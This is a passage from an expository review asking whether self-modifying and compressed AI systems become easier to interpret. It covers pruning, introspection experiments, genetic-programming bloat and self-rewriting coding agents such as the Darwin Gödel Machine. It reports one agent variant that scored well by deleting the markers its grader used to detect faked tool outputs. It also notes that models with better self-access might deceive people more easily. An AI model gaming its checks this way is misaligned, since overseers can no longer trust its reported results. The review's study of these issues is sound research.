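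Later studies also find that sparsity makes models easier to interpret. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that a substantial share of the weights remaining in sparse models can be explained one at a time, which is not true of dense models. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) takes an ordinarily trained model and trains it further to use fewer attention links. The model's performance held up and its pathways became simpler. These pathways overlapped only partly with the original model's, though more than chance would produce. The extra training had partly replaced the old way of doing the task, so studying the sparse version reveals less about the dense one than a reader might hope.

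Superposition can also move to another part of the network. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), an earlier design made individual neurons purer but let mixed features pass through a neighbouring step that rescales the neurons' output.

### Models that engineers have already compressed

Engineers routinely streamline large models to save money, by pruning (deleting weights), quantising (storing each weight with fewer digits) or distilling (training a smaller model to imitate a larger one). If step 3 held generally, the streamlined models should be easier to interpret than the originals.

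The effect of pruning depends partly on how one picks the weights to delete. The simplest method, magnitude pruning, deletes the smallest. Suppose one weight is 0.1 and usually multiplies an input of 10, while another is 0.5 and usually multiplies an input of 0.1. The first contributes 1 to the result and the second only 0.05, but magnitude pruning deletes the first. A method called Wanda also considers the size of the inputs, so it deletes the second.

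In *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) pruned three small language models with both methods and trained new sparse autoencoders on the results. In Google's Gemma 3 1B, removing 60% of the weights with Wanda made the model's activity simpler but also broke the model. The share of activity that the autoencoder failed to capture fell from 37% to 24%, which looks like support for the claim, but perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, rose from 64 to more than 110,000. In Meta's Llama 3.2 1B, magnitude pruning of half the weights made the activity harder to capture, and the share the autoencoder missed rose from 36% to 49%.

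They also asked which features survived. After magnitude pruning removed 30% of Gemma 3's weights, 76% of the rarest features had a close match in the pruned model, compared with 15% of the most common. They suggest that common features depend on weights that many features share, so almost any deletion disturbs them. If that is right, pruning damages general-purpose structure first and leaves specialised features in place, which is nearly the opposite of what the streamlining argument predicts. However, two dictionaries trained on the same unpruned model from different random starting points shared fewer than 4% of their features, so the survival figures are more useful for comparing features and pruning methods than for counting what the model has kept.

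Pruning can also break tools that researchers built for the original model. Gupte, Zhang and Khalili (2026), in *When Pruning Meets Interpretability*, show that the damage to an existing sparse autoencoder depends on

ε² = E‖ΔW x‖²,

the average squared change in a layer's output when pruning changes its weights by ΔW. Magnitude pruning ignores the inputs x and so does the most damage, and the middle layers of a model suffer more than the first and last. Some of the damage is easy to miss, because an autoencoder can score 0.99 overall while 5% of its features respond to the wrong things. With gentler pruning, the old tools mostly keep working. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) found this for two models pruned with Wanda, and Borobia and colleagues found it at up to 50% pruning. But an unbroken tool only means that the model is about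 as readable as before.

Results for image models are similarly mixed. *When Does Pruning Benefit Vision Representations?* (2025) cites one study in which light pruning made a network easier to explain and heavy pruning made it harder, and another that found no significant relationship. *Investigating the Effect of Network Pruning on Performance and Interpretability* (2024) reports that its interpretability score was not always meaningful, particularly for networks that pruning had made inaccurate. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) found that pruning made a vision transformer's weights, but not its computation, more modular.

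Quantisation seems to do little to remove a network's surplus parts or expose them. *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (2025) reports no drastic changes, and about the same number of dead neurons (neurons that never respond to anything) after quantisation as before. Removing or exposing surplus parts would probably change that number.

Distillation can force a larger reorganisation. *What Survives Distillation?* (2026) examines DistilGPT-2, a 6-layer model trained to imitate the 12-layer GPT-2. Any circuit that relied on GPT-2's upper layers has no direct counterpart in the smaller model. If the smaller model does the same job, it must do it differently, so an explanation of GPT-2 can't simply carry over.

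These studies give little sign that the compression engineers use in practice makes models more readable. Gao and colleagues' models differ from the others in two ways that probably both matter. They lost 99.9% of their weights rather than half, and they trained under that limit from the start, so they could learn tidy arrangements that deleting weights from an already tangled network can't produce.

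### Turning networks into code

If a network's learned method could be rewritten as ordinary code, the old arguments about programs that read their own source would apply to it again. In 2023, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed this kind of rewriting as a route to safe AI. A neural network would learn a task, an automated tool would extract what it had learned as a program, and software would prove that the program met a specification. People could then discard the network and run the verified program.

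*Opening the AI black box* (2024), by Eric Michaud and colleagues, describes a system that turns small networks into Python code with no human involved. The networks process a sequence one item at a time. The system looks for a way to describe a network's internal states as whole numbers, then searches for simple formulas that connect each state to the next. It succeeded on 32 of 62 simple algorithmic tasks, such as adding binary numbers. Short programs exist for these tasks, so the test shows that a simple method can be hidden in a network's weights and that software can sometimes recover it. The test did not cover networks whose knowledge has no short description. Theory suggests that any faithful program for such a network would be very long.

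Researchers have since tried the idea on language models, one part at a time. *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (2026) uses a language model to write candidate programs for each attention head, ranks them by how well they reproduce the head's behaviour, and replaces the original heads with the best programs. The programs approximated a substantial fraction of attention patterns, and the replacements did not substantially change what the model did.

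This is real progress, since a person can read the replacement programs and a computer can analyse them, but it is partial. An attention pattern determines which earlier words a model draws on at each point. Most of the processing of those words happens in other weights, which the programs don't replace. The programs are also approximations, so a proof about a program would hold for a model that ran it but not for the original head, which might behave differently on some rare input.

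In both projects, the researchers built a tool specifically to convert the network into code. Neither network was becoming more like code as it improved, and a self-improving system would need a reason to do the conversion. It might have one if code were easier for it to modify safely, but the code would also have to run at a competitive speed.

### Whether models can report on their own workings

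A model that could accurately describe its own internal states would be partly transparent to itself, and its descriptions might make it somewhat more transparent to people. This is hard to test because language models are trained on a great deal of human writing about inner life, so they can produce convincing descriptions that aren't based on their actual internal states.

Anthropic's Jack Lindsey avoided this problem by planting a state whose content he already knew. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), he records the pattern of activity that goes with a concept, adds it to a model's activity during an unrelated conversation, and asks whether the model notices an injected thought. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models in the test, did best, but Opus 4.1 identified the concept only about 20% of the time under the most favourable settings. Lindsey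 calls this "limited, functional" introspective awareness and stresses that the situation is unlike anything that happens in ordinary use.

Other researchers have repeated the experiment with open models, and the results vary a good deal with the wording of the prompt. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) found that a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters normally denies that anyone has injected a concept. When the researchers first showed it a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, its detection rate rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6%. The information its answers carried about which of nine concepts had been injected also rose, from 0.61 to 1.05 bits. Perfect identification would be about 3.2 bits, so the model was still usually vague or wrong about the content.

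The researchers also examined the model's internal activity while it denied the injection. The middle layers showed clear signs of detection, but the last few layers weakened them before they could affect the answer. The model's report was therefore less accurate than its internal state, and an observer with access to that activity would have learned more than one who only asked the model.

In some of the successes, the model may only have inferred that something was wrong because the injected concept made the ordinary text of the conversation look improbable to it. It could do this without any access to the injection itself. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald investigated this possibility in 2026 under the name "probability matching". The distinction matters for self-improvement because a system that only detects that something is odd has learned very little about where the fault is.

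Training can make detection much more reliable. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) cites an experiment in which a small amount of extra training let models detect injections with up to 95.5% accuracy and no false alarms, and name 71.2% of concepts that had not appeared in that training. It therefore seems that developers could cultivate this ability. But the ability concerns passing states, such as a currently active concept, and to streamline itself a system would need to know what its weights do on inputs it has not yet received. None of these tests involves asking a model which of its parts it could do without. Lindsey also points out that a model with better access to its own states might be better at deceiving people about them.

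Compressing models seems to make them slightly worse at explaining themselves. *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (2026) compared models' explanations of their answers before and after quantisation, and found that quality generally fell, by up to 4.4%. Human readers rated some of the explanations for trustworthiness and coherence. Another language model, given a similar task, did not detect the full effect.

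## Experiments on when evolution adds surplus structure and when it removes it

Evolution can improve a design without understanding how it works. It copies the best designs so far, changes the copies at random, and keeps the ones that do well. Many self-improving systems run a similar loop in which a language model proposes the changes, so whether evolution removes useless parts is relevant to step 1 of the claim (that a system has reason to remove surplus structure). In computer experiments that reward only performance, useless parts usually accumulate.

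### Why evolved programs grow

Genetic programming evolves computer programs. It scores every program in a population on some task, discards most of the low scorers, and makes new programs from the rest. Some are mutated copies, and others come from crossover, which replaces a random piece of one program with a random piece of another. The programs commonly get much longer without getting much better, which researchers call bloat. *Computational Complexity Analysis of Genetic Programming* (2018) notes that bloated programs can take longer to run, be harder to interpret and make the search less effective. *Digital Ecosystems* (2009) notes that bloat also appears in other kinds of search where solutions can vary in length.

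One explanation is that there are more long programs than short ones that do the same thing. Suppose a task needs three instructions in a fixed order, and the language also has two instructions that do nothing, "add 0" and "multiply by 1". Only one program of three instructions does the task, but 8 programs do it in four instructions, 40 in five and 160 in six. A search that wanders among equally good programs will mostly come across the longer ones.

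Another explanation is that useless code protects useful code from random changes, which usually damage a working program or make no difference. If a program has ten instructions and all of them matter, a change to one instruction always affects useful code. Adding 90 useless instructions lowers that chance to 10%. The padded program scores no better, but its offspring are more likely to work, so its descendants spread. *On The Nature Of The Phenotype In Tree Genetic Programming* (2024), which reviews these explanations, points out that padding also makes a program harder to improve.

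A third explanation is that crossover produces many very short programs. Most are too short to do the task, so selection discards them and the next generation descends from longer ones.

The same review describes Tackett's 1994 finding that programs grew in proportion to the strength of selection for performance, and didn't bloat at all when the search ignored fitness.

*Long-Term Evolution of Genetic Programming Populations* (2017) followed populations of programs for thousands and sometimes tens of thousands of generations. Some programs came to contain hundreds of thousands of useless instructions, often in sections that always gave the same value. For example, 0 × (a + b) is 0 whatever a and b are, so crossover can change anything inside the brackets without affecting the answer. Eventually, every program had the same fitness for tens or even hundreds of generations at a time. With no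 fitness differences for selection to act on, program size drifted down as well as up.

These instructions are surplus for the task, but they help a program leave working descendants. In that respect, they resemble the backup copies that Omohundro expected a self-improving system to keep.

### Charging for length

Engineers can limit bloat by capping program size, by preferring the shorter of two programs that score the same, or by subtracting a penalty for length from the score. The last of these is called parsimony pressure. In its simplest form, a program's fitness is

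F = S − λn,

where S is its score on the task, n is its number of instructions, and λ is the charge for each instruction. Here are three hypothetical programs under different charges:

| Program | F when λ = 0 | F when λ = 0.02 | F when λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny (scores 60, 2 instructions) | 60 | 59.96 | 58 |
| Short (scores 90, 40 instructions) | 90 | 89.2 | 50 |
| Long (scores 91, 140 instructions) | 91 | 88.2 | −49 |

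With no length penalty (λ = 0), the long program wins because it scores one point more. The short program wins once λ exceeds 0.01, and above about 0.79 the tiny program wins even though it does the task badly. Whoever sets λ therefore decides how much performance to give up for brevity. Preferring the shorter program only when scores are equal avoids this decision, but it would keep the long program here because the extra hundred instructions add a point.

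Weight decay played a similar role in the network that learned clock addition. Removing padding helps human readers, but a penalty on length applies equally to code that is clear but wordy, so a strong penalty could push programs towards the dense style of minified code.

### A circuit with cells that should not have mattered

*An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes an electronic circuit that Adrian Thompson evolved in the mid-1990s. The chip was a grid of simple components, or cells, that software could rewire. Thompson limited the circuit to a block of 100 cells and evolved a configuration that could tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone. The circuit had no clock, and signals passed through each cell in a few nanoseconds, while each cycle of the tones lasted at least a tenth of a millisecond. After about 4,100 generations of testing on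 the real chip, the best circuit appeared to work perfectly.

Thompson then looked for the parts it didn't need. Tracing the wiring showed that only about half of the cells and wires had any path to the output. He also wrote a program that fixed the output of one randomly chosen cell at a time, keeping the change if the circuit still worked and undoing it if not. In the end, 32 cells were doing the work. (Popular accounts often say 37.)

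But a few cells with no path to the output still affected how the circuit behaved. Fixing one of them at a constant value severely degraded the circuit, while fixing others caused only stray pulses or short delays. Thompson suspected that these cells affected their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling. Researchers later found that the cells lay beside wires where tiny delays mattered, but they still couldn't fully explain how the circuit measured the length of a pulse.

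This illustrates why step 2 (finding surplus structure and removing it safely) is hard. An engineer who trusted the wiring diagram would have removed cells that the circuit needed. The automatic test missed the importance of some cells in one corner because fixing any one of them did too little harm to detect, but fixing all of them made the circuit noticeably worse. Thompson had to watch an oscilloscope for several minutes at a time to catch the rare errors. A self-improving system that tested each deletion separately could lose performance in the same way, through a long series of changes that each looked harmless.

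The finished circuit was very lean but hard to understand. Human designers usually divide a circuit into modules and limit how the modules interact, so they can understand one module at a time. The evolved circuit had many feedback loops and no modular layout, because the scoring did not reward one.

The circuit also depended on conditions that the diagram didn't show. It worked across the 10 °C range in which it had evolved, but became less reliable when Thompson warmed the chip with a light bulb or opened the windows on a cool evening. When he loaded the best configuration into another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%. Someone who knew what the circuit was for could have predicted its output under familiar conditions, but probably not these failures.

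Thompson suggests that the number of working cells may have been small because this protected the circuit against mutation, which is also why evolved programs often get longer. When the total number of cells is fixed, random mutations are less likely to damage a circuit that relies on fewer cells. The need for protection can therefore favour padding when a design has room to grow, and a small working core when it doesn't.

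### Genomes in large and small populations

Living things pay for useless DNA because they have to copy it, but the cost is often tiny. Natural selection can reliably remove a sequence only if its cost is large enough to stand out from luck. As a rough rule, this requires

s > 1/N,

where s is the fraction by which the sequence reduces an organism's expected number of offspring, and N is the effective size of the population, which is often much smaller than a simple head count. Suppose a useless stretch of DNA reduces offspring by one in a million. In a population with an effective size of 10,000, the threshold is one in ten thousand, so chance decides whether the DNA spreads or disappears. In a population of 100 million, the threshold is one in a hundred million, and selection will tend to remove it.

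In 2003, the biologists Michael Lynch and John Conery used this reasoning to explain why animals and plants, which have relatively small populations, often have much larger genomes than microbes. Only 1–2% of human DNA, for example, codes for proteins. Some of the remaining DNA controls when genes are active, and biologists disagree about how much of the remainder is surplus.

*Pelagibacter ubique*, one of the most abundant bacteria in the ocean, is near the other extreme. When Stephen Giovannoni and colleagues published its genome in 2005, it was the smallest known for a free-living cell, with about 1.3 million DNA letters and 1,354 protein-coding genes. They found no broken genes or mobile DNA, and the typical gap between genes was only three letters long. But the bacterium lacks the genes to use sulphate, the most common form of sulphur in seawater, and it can do without them only while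 other organisms supply sulphur in a different form.

Genomes can also shrink when selection is weak. Many bacteria that live in or on a host have very small genomes despite having small populations. Their genomes shrink because bacterial mutations delete DNA more often than they add it, and because the host supplies much of what the lost genes once provided. A small genome may therefore result from either efficient selection or decay, and we can't tell which from its size alone.

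### A minimal cell that nobody fully understands

Biologists have also streamlined a genome deliberately. Hutchison et al. (2016) started with a synthetic version of the bacterium *Mycoplasma mycoides* that had 901 genes, and tried to remove everything it didn't need to grow in a rich laboratory medium. Their first design, which relied partly on existing biological knowledge, didn't produce a living cell. They made more progress by breaking genes with randomly inserted pieces of DNA and seeing which cells could still grow. The resulting cell, JCVI-syn3.0, has 473 genes, of which 438 code for proteins and 35 for RNA.

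Breaking genes one at a time can give misleading results. If two genes do the same job, the cell may survive the loss of either but not of both. The designers had to allow for such pairs. *Essential metabolism for a minimal cell* notes that they also kept a few apparently unnecessary genes to make the genome easier to build. The cell is therefore close to minimal for its laboratory conditions, but a smaller one may be possible.

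For 149 of the 473 genes, or about 31%, the researchers couldn't identify a specific function. They had a general idea of what 84 of these did, such as the type of chemical reaction involved, and no idea about the other 65. (The figure of 79 that also appears in the literature is the number of genes that they couldn't assign to any broad category.)

Researchers have since proposed functions for many of these genes. Danchin and Fang (2016), in *Unknown unknowns*, suggested looking for functions as an engineer would, by asking what jobs a cell needs done and which makeshift parts might do them. A 2022 review, *Data Incompleteness May form a Hard-to-Overcome Barrier to Decoding Life’s Mechanism*, describes computer predictions for 66 of the 149. Mushegian, Yamamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Minimal organism JCVI-syn3.0, an engineered derivative of Mycoplasma mycoides*, offered predictions for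 16 of the 56 protein-coding genes that still had no useful annotation, leaving 40. Experiments haven't yet confirmed the new predictions, so biologists have explained fewer genes than they have proposed functions for.

Five of the 16 proteins resemble enzymes that have lost the parts they would need to work, yet the cell dies or grows poorly without them. Another resembles an antidote to a toxin, which the original bacterium presumably needed to protect itself. The designers removed the toxin gene, which should have made the antidote unnecessary, but in later tests the cell still grew worse without it. Mushegian and colleagues think the protein may have a second job. They suggest that some of the other puzzling genes matter because of their effect on neighbouring genes, not because of the proteins they encode.

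A cell can be minimal without being understood. The minimal cell's designers could tell that it needed a gene by breaking the gene and watching the cell fail, without learning what the gene did.

Streamlining still reduced the amount left to explain. *The microbial unknome, a repertoire for microbial chatting?* reports that about 1,600 genes, or 34%, lack experimental evidence of function even in the heavily studied bacterium *E. coli* K12. The two counts use different standards, but the minimal cell seems to have a similar share of unexplained genes and far fewer in total. The number of possible pairwise interactions also falls faster than the number of genes, from 405,450 among 901 genes to 111,628 among 473.

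The cell with the smaller genome takes about 180 minutes to double, compared with about 60 for the wild bacterium. A later version with 19 more genes takes about 120 minutes. Selection for fast growth would therefore favour keeping some of the genes that the designers removed.

### Tidying up an evolved optimiser

In 2023, researchers at Google and UCLA ran an evolutionary search for a better optimiser, the rule that adjusts a network's weights during training. They had to simplify the resulting program considerably to get the optimiser they called Lion.

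Software removed some redundant instructions automatically, and the researchers simplified the rest by hand. One instruction calculated a value that the program always overwrote before using. Two others affected the calculation, but training went just as well without them. Three more squared a number m, took the square root of the result, and divided m by that. If m is −3, this gives 9, then 3, then −1. The final result depends only on whether m is positive or negative, so a single "sign" instruction could replace all three.

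The program also kept an unnecessary running average. In slightly rounded form, it combined the latest gradient g (the direction in which to change the weights) with a stored average v, then used the result to update v:

m = 0.1g + 0.9v

v_new = −0.1g + 1.1m.

Substituting the first line into the second gives

v_new = 0.01g + 0.99v.

The two steps therefore update a simple average that changes by 1% at a time, and the program doesn't need to carry m from one round to the next.

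The finished rule is only a few lines long and uses less memory than AdamW, the standard optimiser the search started from. Because the sign instruction discards the size of m, small and large values produce steps of the same size. From this, the researchers could see why Lion needed a lower learning rate than AdamW, usually 3 to 10 times lower. Removing surplus structure made the rule easier to read and predict in this case, but people and a separate tool removed it after the search had finished.

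### Programs evolved by language models

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, replaces random mutation with changes proposed by language models. One rule it produced assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres. The rule is a few lines of arithmetic that compare the processing power and memory a job needs with what each machine has free. Google estimated that the rule recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources. Google's engineers preferred it to a neural network partly because it was easier to read, debug and predict.

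The AlphaEvolve paper also describes a way to favour simpler programs, by having a language model grade each program's simplicity and adding the grade to its score. This works like a length penalty but could in principle reward clarity too.

Some of AlphaEvolve's output is harder to read. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 complex matrices using 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best general method. The result is a large table of coefficients that a computer can check quickly, but a person reading it would learn little about why the method works.

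*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) gives more detailed measurements from 121 runs of four systems of this type. Each run lasted 100 rounds, and the tasks were mathematical problems and programming competitions. On the mathematical tasks, the best program was typically 1.33 times as long as the starting program and had 1.7 times as many numbers written into it. On the competition tasks, where the starting programs were already long, length barely changed.

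This growth is modest compared with that in genetic programming, though 100 rounds is a short run. Some of the extra lines may also be useful, and a line count can't separate them from bloat. Importing a library adds only one line to the program but may bring in thousands that the program depends on. Edits that added or removed a library were the most likely to improve the score, although there were only 104 of them and the automatic labels were least reliable for this type.

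There is better evidence that much of the later rewriting was unnecessary. Pelleriti and colleagues took mathematical programs from the middle of runs and adjusted their numerical settings without changing their structure. In 13 of 15 comparisons, the adjusted program did at least as well as the best program from the whole run. In one case, it scored 0.886, while the run's best program scored 0.521.

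The searches also kept restoring code they had deleted. In a typical run, about 30% of added lines matched lines the search had removed, often only about five rounds before. In one program, a setting changed from 0.99992 to 0.99988 and back a few rounds later. The 30% figure may overstate the problem, since it includes lines that differ only in their numbers, as well as changes to comments and spacing. But the rate rose during 118 of the 121 runs, so these systems weren't steadily settling on a tidy design.

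The models did sometimes simplify programs successfully. In one run, a model deleted the final phase of a program for a geometry problem, adjusted several settings, and improved the score. But on the competition tasks, two of the four systems produced programs that improved on the public tests while getting worse on the hidden ones for at least 30% of the problems scored. The search can therefore treat code as essential because it earns points on a public test, even if that code is useless or harmful elsewhere.

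Pelleriti and colleagues also tested how repeatable the breakthroughs were. For each of 36 programs that had set a new best score, they gave a language model the original prompt ten more times. The model nearly always wrote a program that ran, but almost never the same program, and the new programs typically scored about 76% as high as the original. Even with the exact prompt, an observer could have roughly predicted the next version's performance but not its code.

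## Experiments with agents that rewrite their own code

Some coding agents apply the same kind of search as AlphaEvolve to their own programs, so their edits show directly whether a self-improving system removes structure it doesn't need. But these agents rewrite only the scaffold around the language model. The model itself, which handles most of each task, stays unchanged and opaque.

### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

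Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, began with a deliberately simple coding agent that consisted of a fixed language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a scaffold with two tools. One tool ran commands, and the other showed the model a file or overwrote the whole file. The system tests a change to its own code on coding problems, whereas the original Gödel machine would need a proof that the change was useful.

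The system keeps an archive of agents, which at first holds only the simple one, and repeats these steps:

1. Pick an agent from the archive to be the parent.
2. Have a separate model, OpenAI's o1, read the parent's code and (usually) the log of a task that the parent failed, and propose one general improvement.
3. Have the parent make that improvement to a copy of its own code.
4. Test the new agent. If it can still edit code, add it to the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent.

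The chance of picking a given agent as the parent is proportional to

1 / (1 + e^(−10(s − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n),

where s is the share of tasks it solves and n is the number of working offspring it already has. An agent that solves half the tasks and has nine offspring gets a weight of 0.050, while one that solves a fifth of them and has no offspring gets 0.047. Weak agents therefore still have a chance, and a change that lowers the score can turn out to be a step towards a better design. The ancestry of the best agent includes two such drops. The length of an agent's program doesn't appear in the formula.

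Over 80 rounds, the best score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, which consists of real problems from open-source Python projects. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Both the self-editing and the archive contributed to the gains. On SWE-bench, the best score was 39% when the original agent made all the edits, and 23% when the system kept just the latest working agent. A full run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000.

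### What the edits added

An appendix to the paper lists the six edits that led to the best SWE-bench agent. After these edits, the agent could view part of a file and replace an exact piece of text in it. It rejected patches that changed only test files, and it summarised older messages when a conversation became too long for the model. It also produced up to three candidate patches for each problem, showed the model its earlier attempts and their test results, and submitted the patch that did best.

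Nearly all of this is additional code. The line numbers in the listings show that the agent's main file grew from 203 lines to 347 and its editing tool from 155 to 242. The agent also wrote 196 lines of tests. One edit removed the command for overwriting a whole file, but the replacement still made the tool 30 lines longer. The main file of the best Polyglot agent more than doubled, from 188 lines to about 450. These counts come from two lineages and include both useful and surplus code.

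Some of the additions seem unnecessary. The final SWE-bench agent makes at most three attempts at a problem and stops early if it has three valid patches. Each attempt produces at most one patch, so the patch limit has no effect at these settings, yet the code checks it in two places. After choosing the best patch, the agent runs the tests again but only records the result in the log. This extra run doesn't help solve the problem, though the log entry might help the model that later reads the log to diagnose a failure.

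The listings also contain a small example of streamlining. One edit to the Polyglot agent deleted example code that ran only if someone launched its file by itself. The same edit added other code to the file, which ended up four lines longer.

The growth isn't surprising, because the experiment gave the system little reason to streamline. Deleting code without changing the score brought no reward. In its prompt, o1 was asked what feature or tool "could be added or improved", with no mention of removing anything. The starting agent was also simple, with little to remove. The results are weak evidence about what a large, cluttered system would do if it were penalized for its size.

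Even when the agent ran short of a resource, its code grew. When conversations became too long for the model, the system added 77 lines of code to summarise them. Zhang and colleagues also report that the higher-scoring agents cost more to run than the original, although some expensive agents did worse than cheaper ones.

Testing for performance alone can favour a simpler design. Two agents in the archive had nearly the same goal, finer control over file editing. One kept the old overwrite command and added separate modes for editing by line and by piece of text. This made the tool 162 lines longer, and the agent scored 23.3%. The other replaced the old command with a single command for exact replacement, which added 30 lines, and it scored 40.5%. But this is only one pair, and the higher-scoring agent came from a parent that already had other improvements.

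### What a reader can predict

The code in these listings is readable, with descriptive names, comments and short functions, much like the code that language models learn from. Zhang and colleagues inspected the changes by hand and found no sign that the agents had memorised answers to particular tests. They did this without the special tools that researchers need to interpret even a small neural network.

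Reading the code can also reveal failures in advance. An edit to an ancestor of the best Polyglot agent changed how its editing tool inserts text. When the model uses it to insert text at line 1, the tool puts the text after line 1 but reports that it went in at line 1. The tool rejects line numbers below 1, so the model can't use this command to add text at the top of an existing file. Someone who knew only that the agent was trying to edit files correctly would not have predicted this. The mistake survived selection on test scores, perhaps because the agent had other ways to edit a file.

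A reader can learn much less from the code about what the model will do. When two patches do equally well on the tests, the SWE-bench agent prompts the language model to choose between them. A reader can find the line of code that does this, but the choice depends on the model's weights.

The same scaffold can perform very differently with different models. The best SWE-bench agent, with its scaffold unchanged, solved 50% of tasks with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 59.5% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 33% with OpenAI's o3-mini. With the simple starting scaffold, the three models had scored 20%, 19% and 23%, so o3-mini went from best to worst. Neither the code nor the starting scores would have led an observer to expect this.

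Some scaffolds also change while they are in use. Ren and colleagues describe Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its own tools while solving a problem. An auditor who read its program only before the run would not have seen those changes.

Self-modifying agents can also remove the parts that people rely on to check them. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues used the Darwin Gödel Machine to reduce false reports in which the model writes out the results of a tool it never ran. One variant scored well without solving the problem, by deleting the markers that the scoring program used to detect these reports.

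Zhang and colleagues warn that repeated self-modification could lead to "increasingly complex and uninterpretable internal logic". They also suggest that a system like theirs could make itself more transparent if the evaluation rewarded transparency. This seems possible, since models already write readable code without that reward. But the evaluation would have to measure transparency in a way the agent couldn't tamper with, which would take some care, judging by the deleted markers.

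### Letting the agent edit how it edits

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the agent can't change the step that turns a failure into a proposed improvement. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) made that step editable too. A hyperagent is a single program in which one part performs tasks and another part rewrites the whole program, including itself, though the language model is still fixed.

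The original design relied on agents getting better at editing their own code as they got better at coding. Getting better at reviewing research papers doesn't bring the same benefit, so the new system had to improve its editing separately. It improved at coding, reviewing papers, designing rewards for robots and grading mathematical proofs. It also added a persistent memory and a way to track its own performance.

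These additions mainly benefit later versions. When the researchers set hyperagents developed on paper review and robotics to improve at grading mathematics, nearly all of the benefit came from the rewriting part. Someone who judged the program only by how well it currently reviewed papers might have thought much of that part was unnecessary. A recursive system therefore has reason to keep structure that doesn't help with its present task, just as the sorting example suggested it might keep comments.

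An observer has more to keep track of with a hyperagent, because the process that proposes changes can itself change and they would have to read it again in each version. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, that process stays the same from round 1 to round 80, so a person can study it once. The results don't show that the hyperagent design leads to runaway growth, and the researchers say they haven't established unbounded or self-accelerating improvement.

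The Darwin Gödel Machine bases each edit on one failed task. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that can also compare an agent's attempts at two different tasks, or two agents' attempts at the same task. When it compares agents, it prompts the weaker one to work out what the stronger one did differently and adapt that to its own program, rather than copying the stronger agent's code.

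In Liu and colleagues' model of why this helps, each task requires several parts of the scaffold to work, and a failure shows only that at least one is faulty. Suppose a failed task depends on four parts, one of them faulty, and the agent repairs the faulty part 80% of the time if it picks the right one. If it picks at random, its chance of a repair is 0.8 × 1/4 = 20%. If a second failed task shares only two of those parts, and the same fault caused both failures, the fault must be in one of those two, so the chance doubles to 40%. The paper's simulations assume an advantage of this kind, so they show what would follow from better diagnosis but not that real agents achieve it.

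Changes to the scaffold alone raised the Polyglot score of a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model from 50.8% to 93.3%. With the same scaffold, the larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 96.9%.

When choosing which agent to edit, Hyperagents favours those with high scores and few working offspring, while the Mendel Gödel Machine uses the number of tasks an agent and its descendants have solved and failed. Neither of these newer systems penalises longer programs in that choice. None of the three papers reports program size, complexity or readability as a main result. A person can still read the finished scaffolds, but the scores don't measure how concise the code is or how long it would take someone to understand it.

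### Improvement without self-understanding

Like evolution, these systems could in principle improve without any understanding of why a change works. Suppose each edit to an agent is equally likely to raise its score by six points or lower it by six, so the average edit achieves nothing. If the system makes ten edited copies, at least one will almost certainly score six points higher, and the system can make the next ten copies from that one. After five rounds, the score will probably have risen by 30 points without the agent or anyone else working out why any edit helped.

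In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the model o1 reads the agent's code and the log of a failure before it proposes a change. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (He, 2026) tested whether the failure shapes the edit. When the system bases an edit on a failed task, it picks that task at random from those the parent agent failed. If the failure shapes the edit, the new agents should solve the chosen task more often than the other tasks their parents failed.

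Edits in the public logs did not repair the failures that prompted them more often than they repaired the parent agents' other failures. Of 145 edits, 12 (8.3%) repaired the failure that had prompted them, when chance alone would have given about 16. The repair rate for the parents' other failures was 11.6%, and the difference could easily be luck. The test would have detected a ten-point advantage for the prompting failures 96% of the time, but it could have missed an advantage of a few points.

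The diagnoses may still have been useful. The prompt calls for general improvements, and an edit that removed a cause common to all the failures would fix them all equally. Early in the SWE-bench run, three different failures led to the same proposal, to let the agent change a range of lines instead of rewriting whole files. This was a sensible idea, but o1 might have thought of it just from reading the agent's code, without seeing any failures.

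Selection could account for the overall improvement. A typical edit repaired about seven tasks out of 58 and broke about six. In a simulation where edits had no effect on average but varied in quality as much as the real ones, the best score was typically 51%, close to the real run's 50%. Because the simulation's settings came from the same logs, this shows that selection would have been enough to produce the improvement, but not that it was the whole explanation.

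Knowing which failure had prompted an edit would therefore have done little to help an observer predict what the edit would repair. About 13 of the 58 individual results changed with a typical edit, but the total number of tasks solved changed by only about one on average. Some of these changes were probably due to chance, because the same agent can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next.

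When agents edited themselves, about 51% of the new agents could still edit code, compared with about a third when the original agent made every edit. But He found no evidence that better agents' edits raised the score by more. The agents seem to have become less likely to break themselves without becoming better at choosing improvements.

Feedback about a failure can guide an edit under some conditions. In controlled experiments, small models revised their own written instructions after seeing a failure. Showing Qwen3-4B the failure itself, rather than another failure of the same type, made it 20 percentage points more likely to repair that failure. For Phi-4-mini, the advantage was 7 points and could have been due to chance.

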